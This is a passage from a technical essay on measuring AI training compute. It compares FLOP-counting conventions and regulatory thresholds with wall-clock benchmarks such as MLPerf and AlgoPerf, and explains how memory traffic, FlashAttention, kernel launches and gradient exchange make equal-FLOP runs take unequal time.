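3 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOPs

Both figures are for the same run, but the first is above the EU's threshold and the second is well below it, and the gap between them is too large for a 30% margin to cover.

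For training budgets, it is better to count a multiply-add as two operations, because chip makers do so when they publish peak rates. Counting it as one and dividing by those rates halves the predicted training time, and also halves the utilisation calculated from a measured time. Hoffmann and colleagues count two. The Commission doesn't state its convention, but the 6 in its formula 6ND assumes two operations per multiply-add. Papers on image recognition have often counted one, so anyone comparing FLOPs across fields needs to check which convention each paper uses.

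### Embeddings, attention and the xLSTM study

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the 6ND rule against a more detailed count that includes attention and the embedding matrices. For models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, they report detailed counts between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Errors of that size hardly affect a study of similar models with the same context length.

Whether to count embeddings matters mainly for small models. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the embedding matrix of Hoffmann's 73-million-parameter model has about 20 million entries, or 28% of all the parameters. In the 6.8-billion-parameter model the share is under 2%. Leaving embeddings out therefore lowers the count much more for small models than for large ones, which can change the slope of a scaling law fitted to both. But including them can overstate the arithmetic, because Hoffmann's formula treats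 the input embedding as a full matrix multiplication, while a program can look up the right row without doing any arithmetic.

Attention can cause much larger errors, especially when the competing models handle context differently. The compute used by attention grows with the square of the context length. For a Transformer with a width of 2,048, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that attention adds 12.5% to the rest of the compute at a context of 2,048 tokens, 50% at 8,192 and 100% at 16,384. The xLSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Its compute grows only in proportion to the context length, and it needs only a modest amount of extra arithmetic to process the sequence. The 6ND rule gives the same total for the Transformer at all three lengths, and for an xLSTM with as many parameters and training tokens. A comparison at equal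 6ND would therefore let the Transformer use up to twice as much compute as the rule gives, and the results would not show the saving that the xLSTM was designed to make.

Beck and colleagues therefore worked out separate FLOP formulas for each architecture. They trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on budgets from 2.8×10^18 to 8.5×10^22 FLOPs. Across almost all of this range, the xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same FLOPs. The best xLSTM for a given budget was also larger than the best Transformer, probably because the compute saved on attention could be used for more layers or greater width. As the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best size for a Transformer fell sharply while the best size for an xLSTM barely changed. Under the 6ND rule, a longer context adds no FLOPs per token, so the Transformers would not have had to shrink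 to stay within the budget.

Even careful counts of the operations in attention can differ by a factor of about two. When a language model learns to predict the next token, each token may draw only on earlier ones, so nearly half of the products in a full attention calculation are unnecessary. Some programs skip these products, and some counts leave them out.

The Commission limits the 6ND rule to "large" models to keep attention's share of compute small, but its definition of large appears to be a mistake. In a footnote, it requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one-twelfth of the context length. Kaplan and colleagues had instead compared context length with the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. Taken literally, the Commission's definition counts any model with billions of parameters as large, even at a context of a million tokens. At that length,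 attention in a model with a width of 8,000 would need about 16 times the compute that 6ND counts. Few developers would train on such long contexts for more than a small part of a run, so attention would usually add much less to the total.

### Repeated work, inactive parameters and 8-bit numbers

Recomputing all activations repeats the forward pass, which raises the work from 6ND to 8ND, an increase of a third. The extra operations take time and electricity but don't change what the model learns, so whether to count them depends on the purpose. The Commission allows developers to leave them out, as MFU does. Leaving them out of an estimate based on hardware records requires a utilisation figure that also excludes them, because one based on everything the chip did would count the repeated work.

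The largest possible error concerns mixture-of-experts models, which, as *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains, are designed to gain capacity without a proportional rise in compute. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 6×10^24 FLOPs, below the EU's threshold, while counting all parameters gives 1.2×10^26, above even California's. The lower figure is correct because the inactive parameters take no part in the arithmetic for that token. The Commission's version of the 6ND rule uses the total number of parameters only for dense models, in which all parameters are active. For other designs, its general instruction is to count the operations in each pass. The inactive parameters still take up memory,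 which a FLOP count does not measure.

Chips can also run faster at lower precision. An H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers is about twice its rate for 16-bit numbers, because each number takes half the space and the circuits that multiply it are simpler. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This seems sensible for a legal threshold, since a developer can't get under it by switching to a smaller number format. California's wording also covers integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic either. But the Commission's rule makes the hardware method easier to get wrong. If a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic but combines the 16-bit peak rate with a utilisation figure measured against the 8-bit peak, the estimate will be half the true count.

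Counting all floating-point operations equally, regardless of precision, is less helpful to someone choosing a training method. Moving a run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic leaves its FLOP count unchanged, but the run could finish in little more than half the time on the same chips.

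## The case for measuring wall-clock time

The time a run takes to reach a fixed quality reflects both the faster arithmetic of lower precision and any extra iterations needed because of the added rounding error. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, reports that entrants in the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training used several recipes for 4-bit arithmetic. Every entry had to reach a required accuracy, so the times could show which recipes were worth using.

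Elapsed time also includes overhead that the other units leave out, such as waiting for data, sending gradients between chips, recomputing activations and running a slow optimizer. When researchers need the result of one experiment to plan the next, longer runs let them test fewer ideas. If they rent a fixed number of devices at a fixed hourly price, a run that takes twice as long also costs twice as much.

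### Why two research groups chose time

*Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) reported wall-clock time to show which size of Transformer trains fastest. Counting iterations would have ignored the extra work that larger models and batches require. Counting FLOPs would have ignored how much faster modern chips do operations in parallel than one after another. A GPU can do many of a wide layer's multiplications at once, but it has to run the layers of a deep model in sequence.

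In experiments by Li and colleagues, larger models took longer per iteration than smaller ones but needed so many fewer iterations that they reached the same quality sooner. This advantage had a limit. The largest translation model was twice as wide as the second largest and learned more per iteration, but it fell behind when the two were compared by wall-clock time.

The group trained on a mixture of machines, so the raw times were not comparable. To calculate how long each run would have taken on the same hardware, they measured the average time per iteration over 100 iterations on a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU. They also let every model process as many examples at once as would fit in the GPU's memory, so small models benefited from using less memory.

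Dahl and colleagues rejected iteration counts for AlgoPerf because entrants could redefine a step. They also wanted entrants to be free to use unusual methods, such as data echoing, which trains again on examples the program already has when the chip would otherwise be idle until new ones arrive. The model probably learns less from repeated examples than from fresh ones, so the run may need more updates and more FLOPs, but it can still finish sooner.

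Unlike iterations and FLOPs, wall-clock time also reflects the effects of an algorithm's memory use, provided that everyone uses a machine with the same amount of memory. An algorithm that needs little memory can use larger batches and keep the chips busier, while one that needs too much may be impractical even if it takes few updates.

### Three timed contests

In MLPerf Training, entrants compete to train a given model to a given quality in the shortest time. The results page for MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* describes two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use the same model as a reference program, but they can use any type and number of chips and rewrite the software. The open division also allows other models. Organisers discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. They also adjust the time of any run that needs fewer passes through the data than the reference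 program does with the same settings, so entrants gain nothing from a run that finishes early by luck. The closed division therefore mostly measures how fast a system completes a prescribed amount of training.

The June 2026 round covered 95 systems from 24 organisations, with 13 kinds of accelerator. One of its new benchmarks uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In the next round, in November, NVIDIA (2026) reached the target for this model in 4.14 minutes with 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin GPUs. The same number of GPUs from its previous system, the GB300, took 8.03 minutes. The fastest time on this benchmark in that round came from 10,240 of the older GPUs, so a comparison at equal numbers of GPUs is a much better guide to chip speed than the record time.

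AlgoPerf times every entry on the same type of hardware. For the first version, Dahl's group chose a server with eight V100 GPUs, which cloud companies offered widely. Entrants supply the code that sets up the optimizer, updates the parameters, selects the training data and chooses the batch size. The benchmark provides everything else, including the models and the code that loads data and measures time. The organisers run the final timings. Any difference in time should therefore come from the training algorithm, including the quality of its implementation.

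In MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, the same algorithm has to work on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification, and the listed time limits add up to about 95 hours. Entrants can't adjust settings by hand for each task, but they can tune automatically in one of two contests. In the first, an algorithm may try several settings in parallel, and training stops when one of them reaches the target. In the second, all tuning for a task has to happen within a single timed run. The second contest therefore penalizes algorithms that are hard to tune, which matters in practice because researchers often need many runs to find good settings.

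In Karpathy's autoresearch, AI agents rewrite a training program and try to lower the loss it reaches in five minutes on a single GPU, not counting startup and compilation. They may change the model, the optimizer, the batch size and the rest of the training code. The loss is measured in bits per byte of text, so an agent can't lower it merely by splitting the text into different tokens. The time limit allows up to twelve runs an hour and makes it possible to compare very different programs without defining an update or counting operations.

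This freedom also limits what one can learn from a result. If an agent makes the model smaller and its code faster, the loss alone doesn't show which change helped. Five minutes on an H100 is also a larger compute budget than five minutes on a slower GPU. A larger model may outperform a smaller one on the H100 but do worse on the slower GPU, where it would complete too few updates.

| Contest | Machine | What entrants may change | Measure | What the rules isolate |
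|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training, closed division | Any, with any number of chips | Hardware and software | Time to a target quality | Speed of the whole system |
| AlgoPerf | One standard server | Training algorithm | Time to a target quality | Speed of the algorithm on that server |
| autoresearch | One GPU | Model, algorithm and code | Loss after five minutes | Quality of the whole program on that GPU |

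Even a timed contest needs rules about which time to count. Excluding compilation makes sense when a five-minute test stands in for a much longer run, but it also means a program can compile for ten minutes without that time counting. Chen and colleagues, who adapted Karpathy's testbed, also exclude compilation, along with validation and the first ten updates, although someone waiting for a result has to wait for all of these.

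### Engineering and today's chips

Better engineering can shorten a run without any change to the training method. The cloud company Lambda entered the same GB300 system in two consecutive rounds of MLPerf, about six months apart. Its time on one benchmark fell from 14.25 minutes to 11.59, a 1.23× speedup that Lambda attributes entirely to better software. Wen's group found that the best optimizers were only about 1.1× faster than AdamW, in tokens, for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The two results come from different models and machines, but they suggest that a difference in code quality could easily hide a gain of that size from a better optimizer, or create the appearance of one.

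Wall-clock time depends partly on how well a method is implemented. That is appropriate for someone choosing a program to run tomorrow, because slow code will delay the result. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to know which idea to develop. Dahl and colleagues say they care somewhat about implementation quality but don't want AlgoPerf to become a software benchmark. Sharing most of the code reduces the problem, but entrants still write the optimizer, so a team with better programmers keeps some of its advantage.

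Timing also favours methods that suit existing chips. Setting some of a network's individual weights to zero can remove a large share of its FLOPs, because the program can in principle skip those multiplications. But Dehghani and colleagues explain that current hardware can't process the scattered weights that remain as efficiently as a full matrix, partly because fetching numbers from memory takes so much longer than multiplying them. This approach would therefore tend to do poorly in a timed test, even if a future chip could run it well.

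The result of a timed test can therefore go out of date. Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by also plotting some of their results against FLOPs. Larger models still performed better, so their advantage was not due only to the V100. Dahl's group expects to change AlgoPerf's machine as hardware improves and to rerun the best earlier entries on the new one. Those entries would at first keep batch sizes chosen for the old machine, so their new times would give a lower bound on how well they could perform.

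### Tuning for early progress

Dehghani and colleagues warn that training time is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Researchers who want a short training time can choose settings that make a model improve quickly and then stall. One of their examples compares a short and a long learning-rate schedule for a large image classifier. The short schedule lowered the learning rate early, which made the model better at first but significantly worse by the end. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, and using less of it made the model learn faster but end up less accurate.

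Such cases undermine the common claim that a new method performs almost as well as an old one in a fraction of the time. The old method might match the new one in that same time if it had a shorter schedule, as in the comparison that Kaddour's group warned about.

Fixing a target helps, but the result applies only to that target and that model. If method A reaches the target twice as fast as method B, B may still reach a slightly higher target first, and A may never reach it. This matters for MLPerf because its benchmarks can be short. For its smaller mixture-of-experts benchmark, with 21 billion parameters, MLCommons chose a "representative sliver" of a full training run to keep costs down. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark must also be far shorter than a full run, because 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs is only about 71 device-hours, fewer than the 84 that the 1-billion-parameter model in the earlier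 example needed on H100s.

All of this is a reason to avoid short budgets and easy targets, whatever the unit. Dehghani and colleagues describe the advantage of the short schedule in terms of steps, and a fast start would help just as much under a small FLOP budget. Time is more tempting to game, probably because people care about it directly and can advertise it.

AlgoPerf deals with the problem by making its targets hard to reach. For each task, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each of four standard optimizers, giving every run three-quarters of the entrants' time limit. They reran the best combination 20 times and used the median result as the validation target. An algorithm that starts quickly but levels off below that target gets no credit for the task.

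The five-minute limit in autoresearch offers no such protection. There is some evidence, though, that discoveries from short runs can still help in longer ones. In Chen's study, agents searched for improvements in runs of at most ten minutes, under nine different goals. A further search combined and modified the discoveries to improve model quality, and the researchers trained the resulting program for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.675 for the original program trained on the same amount of data and 2.617 for the original trained with the same number of FLOPs. But an hour is only six times the limit for the search runs. The test also covered a combination of ideas that the agents had selected for quality, so some of the individual discoveries may well have been useless in a longer run.

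### Hours, device-hours, money and energy

Elapsed time is a poor measure of cost when the number of devices can change. The 1-billion-parameter model took 10.5 hours on eight H100s at 40% utilisation. Suppose a developer uses eighty H100s instead, and utilisation falls to 25% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. The run now takes

10.5 hours × (8 / 80) × (40% / 25%) = 1.7 hours

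The table compares these two runs with one on eight older A100s. All three runs use 40,000 iterations and 1.2×10^20 FLOPs. For illustration, we assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour and an A100 costs $0.50. We also assume that an H100, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt at 40% utilisation and 0.8 kilowatts at 25%, and that an A100 draws 0.6 kilowatts.

| Run | Hours | Device-hours | Bill | Electricity |
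|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at 40% utilisation | 10.5 | 84 | $168 | 84 kWh |
| Eighty H100s at 25% utilisation | 1.7 | 135 | $270 | 108 kWh |
| Eight A100s at 40% utilisation | 33 | 267 | $134 | 160 kWh |

Training on eighty H100s instead of eight produces the model about six times sooner and raises the bill by 60%. The extra $102 saves almost nine hours, which is well worth it if a team is waiting for the result. But a team with ten independent experiments would finish sooner by running them side by side on eight GPUs each, which would take 10.5 hours, than by using all eighty GPUs for one experiment after another, which would take about 17. For a team with a fixed number of GPUs and plenty of experiments, device-hours determine how long the whole programme takes.

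Using more devices can also add very little to total device-hours. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time for the DeepSeek-V3 training benchmark from 16 minutes to about four. Scaling efficiency was 97%, so device-hours rose by only about 3%. The figure comes from a vendor reporting on its own system, so a buyer can't assume that every model will scale this well.

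Device-hours reflect the cost only when all the devices rent for the same price. In the table, the A100s use more than three times as many device-hours as the eight H100s and still cost less. A developer with a limited budget needs a comparison in money, which accounts for these price differences. But prices vary between providers and change with demand, so the cheapest method this year may not be the cheapest next year, even on the same chips.

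Energy is the better budget for someone whose electricity supply is limited. According to Koparkar, power limits AI data centres, which is why the company also reports how many tokens per second its systems generate per watt when running trained models. An operator with a full grid connection can't simply add chips, so a method that uses less energy per run allows more runs. Faster hardware can use more energy per run. For example, a chip that halves the training time but draws three times the power uses 50% more energy. MLCommons's results tables have space for power measurements, but each MLPerf Training result is still a time.

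The price of training also excludes the cost of using the model. Li's finding that larger models train faster would be less useful if they were always more expensive to run. To test this, Li's group trained language models of different sizes for 1,000,000 seconds each, or about 11.6 days, and fine-tuned them on a language task. The group then compressed the models by storing parameters at lower precision or setting small ones to zero. At most memory sizes, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one.

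## Why equal FLOP counts can take unequal time

Two methods with equal FLOP counts can take unequal time on the same machine because a chip may have to wait for data before it can compute. The data may come from the chip's own memory, an earlier operation or another chip, and some methods involve far more waiting than others.

### Waiting for memory

A GPU keeps parameters and activations in a large main memory that is slow compared with its arithmetic units. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the A100 as an example. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and supplies 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 cores also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these supply about 19 terabytes per second. A typical operation reads its inputs from main memory, computes on the chip and writes the results back.

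Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs an operation performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed an operation can reach. Slides from ATPESC (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing course, give the formula:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a slope that flattens out at the peak rate, like a roof. On the slope, the operation is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not help. On the flat part it is compute-bound, and faster memory would not help. For an H100, with 989 teraFLOP/s and 3.35 terabytes per second, the line bends at

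989 × 10^12 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 295 FLOPs per byte

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, explains that an operation takes at least as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory traffic, and at most as long as the two added together. The table applies these bounds to two operations on an H100. The first multiplies two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, and the second is an elementwise operation that multiplies every entry of one such matrix by a constant.

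| | Matrix multiplication | Elementwise operation |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.4×10^11 | 1.7×10^7 |
| Bytes read and written | 101 million | 67 million |
| FLOPs per byte | 1,365 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic at the peak rate | 0.14 ms | 0.00002 ms |
| Memory traffic | 0.03 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Shortest possible time | 0.14 ms | 0.02 ms |

The elementwise operation has about 1/8,000 of the matrix multiplication's FLOPs but takes a seventh of the time. A program that followed each matrix multiplication with seven elementwise operations would spend half its time on them, although they would add less than 0.1% to its FLOP count.

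Programmers can often reduce this time by fusing operations, so that the chip reads the matrix once, applies several operations and writes the result once. Three separate elementwise operations on the matrix above take at least 0.06 ms, while a fused version does the same FLOPs in 0.02 ms. Fusing helps less in training than in inference, because the program still has to write intermediate results to memory for the backward pass.

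Memory bandwidth rarely limits large matrix multiplications during training. When a layer applies a weight matrix to a batch of tokens, the chip reads each 2-byte weight once and uses it for two FLOPs per token. The intensity is therefore roughly the number of tokens, as long as that number is small compared with the matrix's dimensions. An H100 needs around 300 tokens per copy of the model to be compute-bound. The earlier 1-billion-parameter run processed 62,500 tokens per iteration on each of its eight GPUs, far more than enough.

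The optimizer's update has a much lower arithmetic intensity. Suppose each GPU stores the parameters and gradients in 16-bit numbers and Adam's two running averages in 32-bit numbers. The update then reads 12 bytes and writes 10 for every parameter. For 1 billion parameters, an H100 takes about 6.6 ms to move these 22 gigabytes, while the arithmetic, at one or two dozen operations per parameter, would take a few hundredths of a millisecond at the peak rate. In a run whose iterations last almost a second, 6.6 ms hardly matters. With batches a hundred times smaller, the forward and backward passes would take about 9.5 ms, and the update would be a large part of each iteration.

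FLOP counts also predict run time less reliably as chips improve, because arithmetic has sped up more than memory. An A100 with 2.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth needs 156 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak, about half what an H100 needs. An operation with 200 FLOPs per byte is therefore compute-bound on the A100 and memory-bound on the H100. Designers of new architectures have to account for this. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* warns that a 20% improvement on benchmarks is irrelevant if the chip's efficiency falls by 20%.

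### More FLOPs in less time

FlashAttention is the best-known example of a method that performs more FLOPs but finishes sooner. Attention compares each token with every other token and gives each pair a score. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total for that token, which produces weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much of each token's information goes into the output.

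A standard program writes the whole matrix of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes out the matrix of weights and reads that back too. In one test with a GPT-2 model, Dao's group used 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. Together, the score matrices for all sequences and heads have 1.07 billion entries, or 2.1 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the standard program moves that much data in each of these reads and writes.

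FlashAttention avoids writing these matrices to main memory. It divides them into blocks small enough for on-chip memory and finishes with each block before starting the next. Softmax makes this difficult, because dividing by a row's total seems to require the whole row. The method gets around this in four steps:

- For each row, the program keeps the largest score so far, a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the outputs. To avoid overflow, it subtracts the largest score from every score before taking the exponential.
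- If a new block contains a larger score, the program multiplies the old total and the old outputs by e^(old maximum − new maximum), which makes them consistent with the new block.
- After the last block, it divides the outputs by the total. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as that of standard attention.
- The backward pass needs the weights again, so the program recomputes them block by block from the inputs and a few saved numbers per row.

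The last step adds a seventh matrix product to the six that standard attention needs for a forward and a backward pass. These are the measurements on an A100:

| Forward and backward pass | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention performed 13% more FLOPs than standard attention but ran 5.7 times faster because it moved about one-ninth as much data. The reported FLOP totals look too low for the stated batch, since the forward pass alone should need about 275 billion FLOPs. But the 13% increase is roughly what one extra matrix product would add.

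Another experiment supports memory traffic as the cause. When Dao and colleagues made the blocks larger, the forward pass moved less data and ran faster, until the blocks reached a size of about 256 and something else became the bottleneck. By their analysis, the traffic of standard attention for N tokens grows roughly as N², and that of FlashAttention as N²d²/M, where d is the width of a head and M is the size of the on-chip memory. The saving is large because d² is many times smaller than M. For a typical d of 64, it is 4,096.

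Recomputing activations usually slows training, as it did when Tao's group tried it throughout a model. Here it speeds training up, because the chip can recalculate the weights faster than it can fetch them.

The speedup for a whole model is smaller than for attention alone. FlashAttention trained the language model BERT-large 15% faster than the MLPerf record of the time, and it trained GPT-2 up to three times faster than two widely used programs. Approximate forms of attention skip much of the arithmetic, yet FlashAttention was faster than all those tested for sequences of up to 512 tokens. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, some of them began to overtake it, so a large enough saving in FLOPs can still make up for inefficient memory use.

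Later versions addressed other bottlenecks. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among a GPU's cores, and FlashAttention-3 made the H100 calculate softmax for one block while multiplying matrices for another. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Nvidia's B200, which multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster. In each clock cycle, a B200 core can perform 8,192 FLOPs of matrix multiplication but only 16 exponentials, so one exponential takes as long as 512 FLOPs of matrix multiplication.

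For a block of 128×128 scores with heads 128 wide, the matrix products need 8.4 million FLOPs and the softmax needs 16,384 exponentials. Each set of operations takes 1,024 cycles on a B200 core. On an H100 core, the matrix products would take twice as long as the exponentials. FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on other arithmetic units, again adding FLOPs to save time. It reaches up to 1,613 teraFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak, and is up to 1.3 times faster than a version of Nvidia's library.

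In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) raised average throughput on a B200 by another 7.3% across 24 test cases, partly by replacing more of the exponentials. They expect this replacement to matter less on the newer B300, which calculates exponentials twice as fast. The bottleneck may therefore differ between the two chips, even though attention requires the same number of FLOPs on both.

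Lower precision has a similar problem. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes attention in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the newest chips can multiply much faster. But converting the numbers is memory-bound, and each of the six matrices involved normally needs two converted copies, so the conversion can take up a substantial part of the time. *FLAMIA* uses a scaling scheme designed to avoid the second copies.

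### Waiting for earlier results

A chip also loses time when operations have to happen one after another. A classic recurrent network can't calculate its state after token 500 until it has the state after token 499. A Transformer layer has no such dependency, so during training, when the whole text is available from the start, it can process all the tokens at once.

Suppose both kinds of network apply a 4096×4096 matrix to 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Either way, this takes

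2 × 64 × 2,048 × 4,096² = 4.4 × 10^12 FLOPs

The Transformer can do this work in one large multiplication, which takes at least 4.4 ms on an H100. The recurrent network needs 2,048 small multiplications in sequence, each for only 64 tokens. The arithmetic for each would take 2.2 microseconds, but reading the matrix and the states from main memory takes about 10 microseconds. The total is about 21 ms, nearly five times as long for the same FLOPs. A program that keeps the matrix on the chip can avoid most of the rereading, but each step is still small and can't start until the previous one finishes. Many newer recurrent designs, including the xLSTMs in Beck's scaling study, have simpler recurrences that let a chip process a chunk of tokens in parallel.

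Transformers do have sequential dependence between layers, so a deep model can take longer than a wide one with the same FLOPs. Dehghani and colleagues tested this with Vision Transformers, which classify images. They made some models deeper and others wider, and measured the time per image on Google's TPU v3 chips. Four of their models make the trade-off clear:

| Layers | Feed-forward width | Billion FLOPs per image | Time per image | Accuracy |
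|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,024 | 2.25 | 0.32 ms | 55.7% |
| 12 | 3,072 | 4.44 | 0.35 ms | 58.3% |
| 48 | 1,024 | 4.43 | 0.64 ms | 61.8% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 7.80 | 0.68 ms | 63.3% |

The models in the second and third rows have almost identical FLOP counts, but the deep one takes 83% longer. It is also 3.5 points more accurate, so depth looks better at equal FLOPs. The widest model needs 76% more FLOPs than the 48-layer one, but it takes only 6% longer and is 1.5 points more accurate, so width looks better at roughly equal time. Sequential dependence may not explain the whole difference in speed, because wide layers also have larger matrices, which chips tend to multiply more efficiently.

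FLOPs predicted time well when the models differed only in depth. Going from 6 layers to 48 multiplied the FLOPs by 7.3 and the time by 7.1. The predictions failed when layer shape changed, so a FLOP count predicts time much more reliably within a family of similar models than between families.

### Small and scattered operations

A GPU runs its operations as programs called kernels, and the computer's main processor has to launch each one. A launch takes about the same time however much arithmetic the kernel does. If each kernel does little arithmetic, the GPU finishes it before the next one arrives and spends most of its time idle.

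*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn et al., 2023) measured this effect in BERT-Base, a 12-layer Transformer. Processing one sequence of 128 tokens took 13.6 ms, and processing four, which needs four times the FLOPs, took 13.4 ms. A model twice as wide, whose matrix multiplications need about four times the FLOPs of the original's, also took 13.4 ms. BERT processed a single example more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak rate was 2.75 times higher.

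These tests covered only the use of trained models. Training usually involves larger batches, so launches matter less, but they can still slow down a small model. Suppose each iteration uses 2,000 kernels and launching each one takes 5 microseconds, for a total of 10 ms. In the 1-billion-parameter run, each iteration kept the GPU busy for nearly a second, so the processor could easily launch kernels ahead of time. A model a thousand times smaller, with as many kernels and the same batch, would need only about 1 ms of arithmetic per iteration, so the launches would determine its speed. Programmers can avoid most of this overhead with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels and replay it with a single launch, if the sequence and array sizes don't change.

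A design that saves FLOPs by adding operations can therefore be slower than the original. The Funnel Transformer shortens its sequences as they pass through the network, which removes 42% of BERT's multiply-adds. It trains 33% faster than BERT, but it was slower at inference in tests by Fernandez's group because its extra pooling layers need their own kernel launches. According to Dehghani's group, splitting a layer's weights into several smaller matrices can remove 75% of the FLOPs and still run more slowly on a GPU, which is better suited to one large multiplication.

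Setting individual weights to zero, known as unstructured sparsity, can produce an even larger gap between FLOPs and time. Suppose 75% of a matrix's weights are zero, in random positions. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks, and they can skip a block only if all its weights are zero. The probability of that is 0.75^16, or about 1%, for a 4×4 block and practically zero for a 16×16 block.

The program could instead store only the weights that remain, but then it also has to store their positions. If each weight and each position takes 2 bytes, the matrix still needs half its original memory. Reading it takes at least half as long as before, even though only a quarter of the FLOPs remain. Scattered reads are also less efficient than reading a contiguous block, so the saving is likely to be smaller.

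Sparsity saves much more time when the zeros follow a pattern that suits the chip. Dao's group built a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of the attention matrix and ran two to four times faster than the ordinary version. It only approximates full attention, because it ignores some pairs of tokens. Nvidia's chips also support a prescribed pattern of zeros within weight matrices. The H100's specification sheet lists a 16-bit rate of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but, as How To Scale Your Model points out, this applies only to matrices with that pattern. The rate for ordinary matrices is half that.

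### Waiting for other chips

The simplest way to use several devices is data parallelism. Each device keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The devices therefore compute different gradients and have to average them before updating the parameters, or the copies would no longer match.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, a gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 2 gigabytes. Eight devices can average their gradients with a method called ring all-reduce:

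- Each device divides its gradient into eight pieces of 0.25 gigabytes. The devices form a ring, and each one sends data only to its neighbour.
- For seven rounds, each device sends on one piece and adds the piece it receives to its own copy. At the end, each device has the complete sum for one of the pieces.
- For seven more rounds, the devices pass the finished sums around the ring until all of them have everything.

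Each device sends 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 gigabytes. *Collective Communication for Large-Scale LLM Training* gives the general amount per device as 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient, where N is the number of devices. Summing the gradients takes less than a billion additions per device, compared with 3.75×10^14 FLOPs for its share of the forward and backward passes.

The time this exchange takes depends on the network. Within a server, each H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others, according to Petronella Tech's *H100 and H200 NVLink Cluster Scaling*. That figure counts both directions, so a GPU can send 450 gigabytes per second, and the exchange takes about 8 ms. Between servers, a typical network provides 400 gigabytes per second for eight GPUs, or 50 for each, so the exchange takes 70 ms.

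The size of the gradient depends on the model, not the batch, so exchanging gradients takes up a larger share of the time as batches get smaller. The table assumes each H100 does its arithmetic at 40% of the peak rate and exchanges gradients only after the arithmetic is done.

| Tokens per batch | Arithmetic | Share of time spent on exchange at 450 GB/s | Share at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 948 ms | 0.8% | 7% |
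| 50,000 | 95 ms | 8% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 9.5 ms | 45% | 88% |

Training programs can hide much of this delay. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the devices can exchange that layer's gradient while they work on the layers before it. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic time. With 500,000 tokens it lasts about 630 ms, long enough to hide either exchange. With 50,000 tokens it lasts 63 ms, which hides the fast exchange but not quite all of the slow one. With 5,000 tokens it lasts about 6 ms, so on the slow network an iteration would take nearly eight times as long as its arithmetic, even with as much overlap as possible.

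According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, the gradient exchange stays hidden behind computation as long as the number of tokens per device exceeds the device's peak FLOP/s divided by its network bandwidth. In a large cluster, the GPUs in a server can combine their gradients first, so that each one sends only an eighth of the total over the slow network. On that basis, *GPUs for LLMs* calculates that each H100 needs at least 2,475 tokens. A B200 on the same network needs 5,625 because it computes 2.25 times faster, which leaves less time to hide the exchange.

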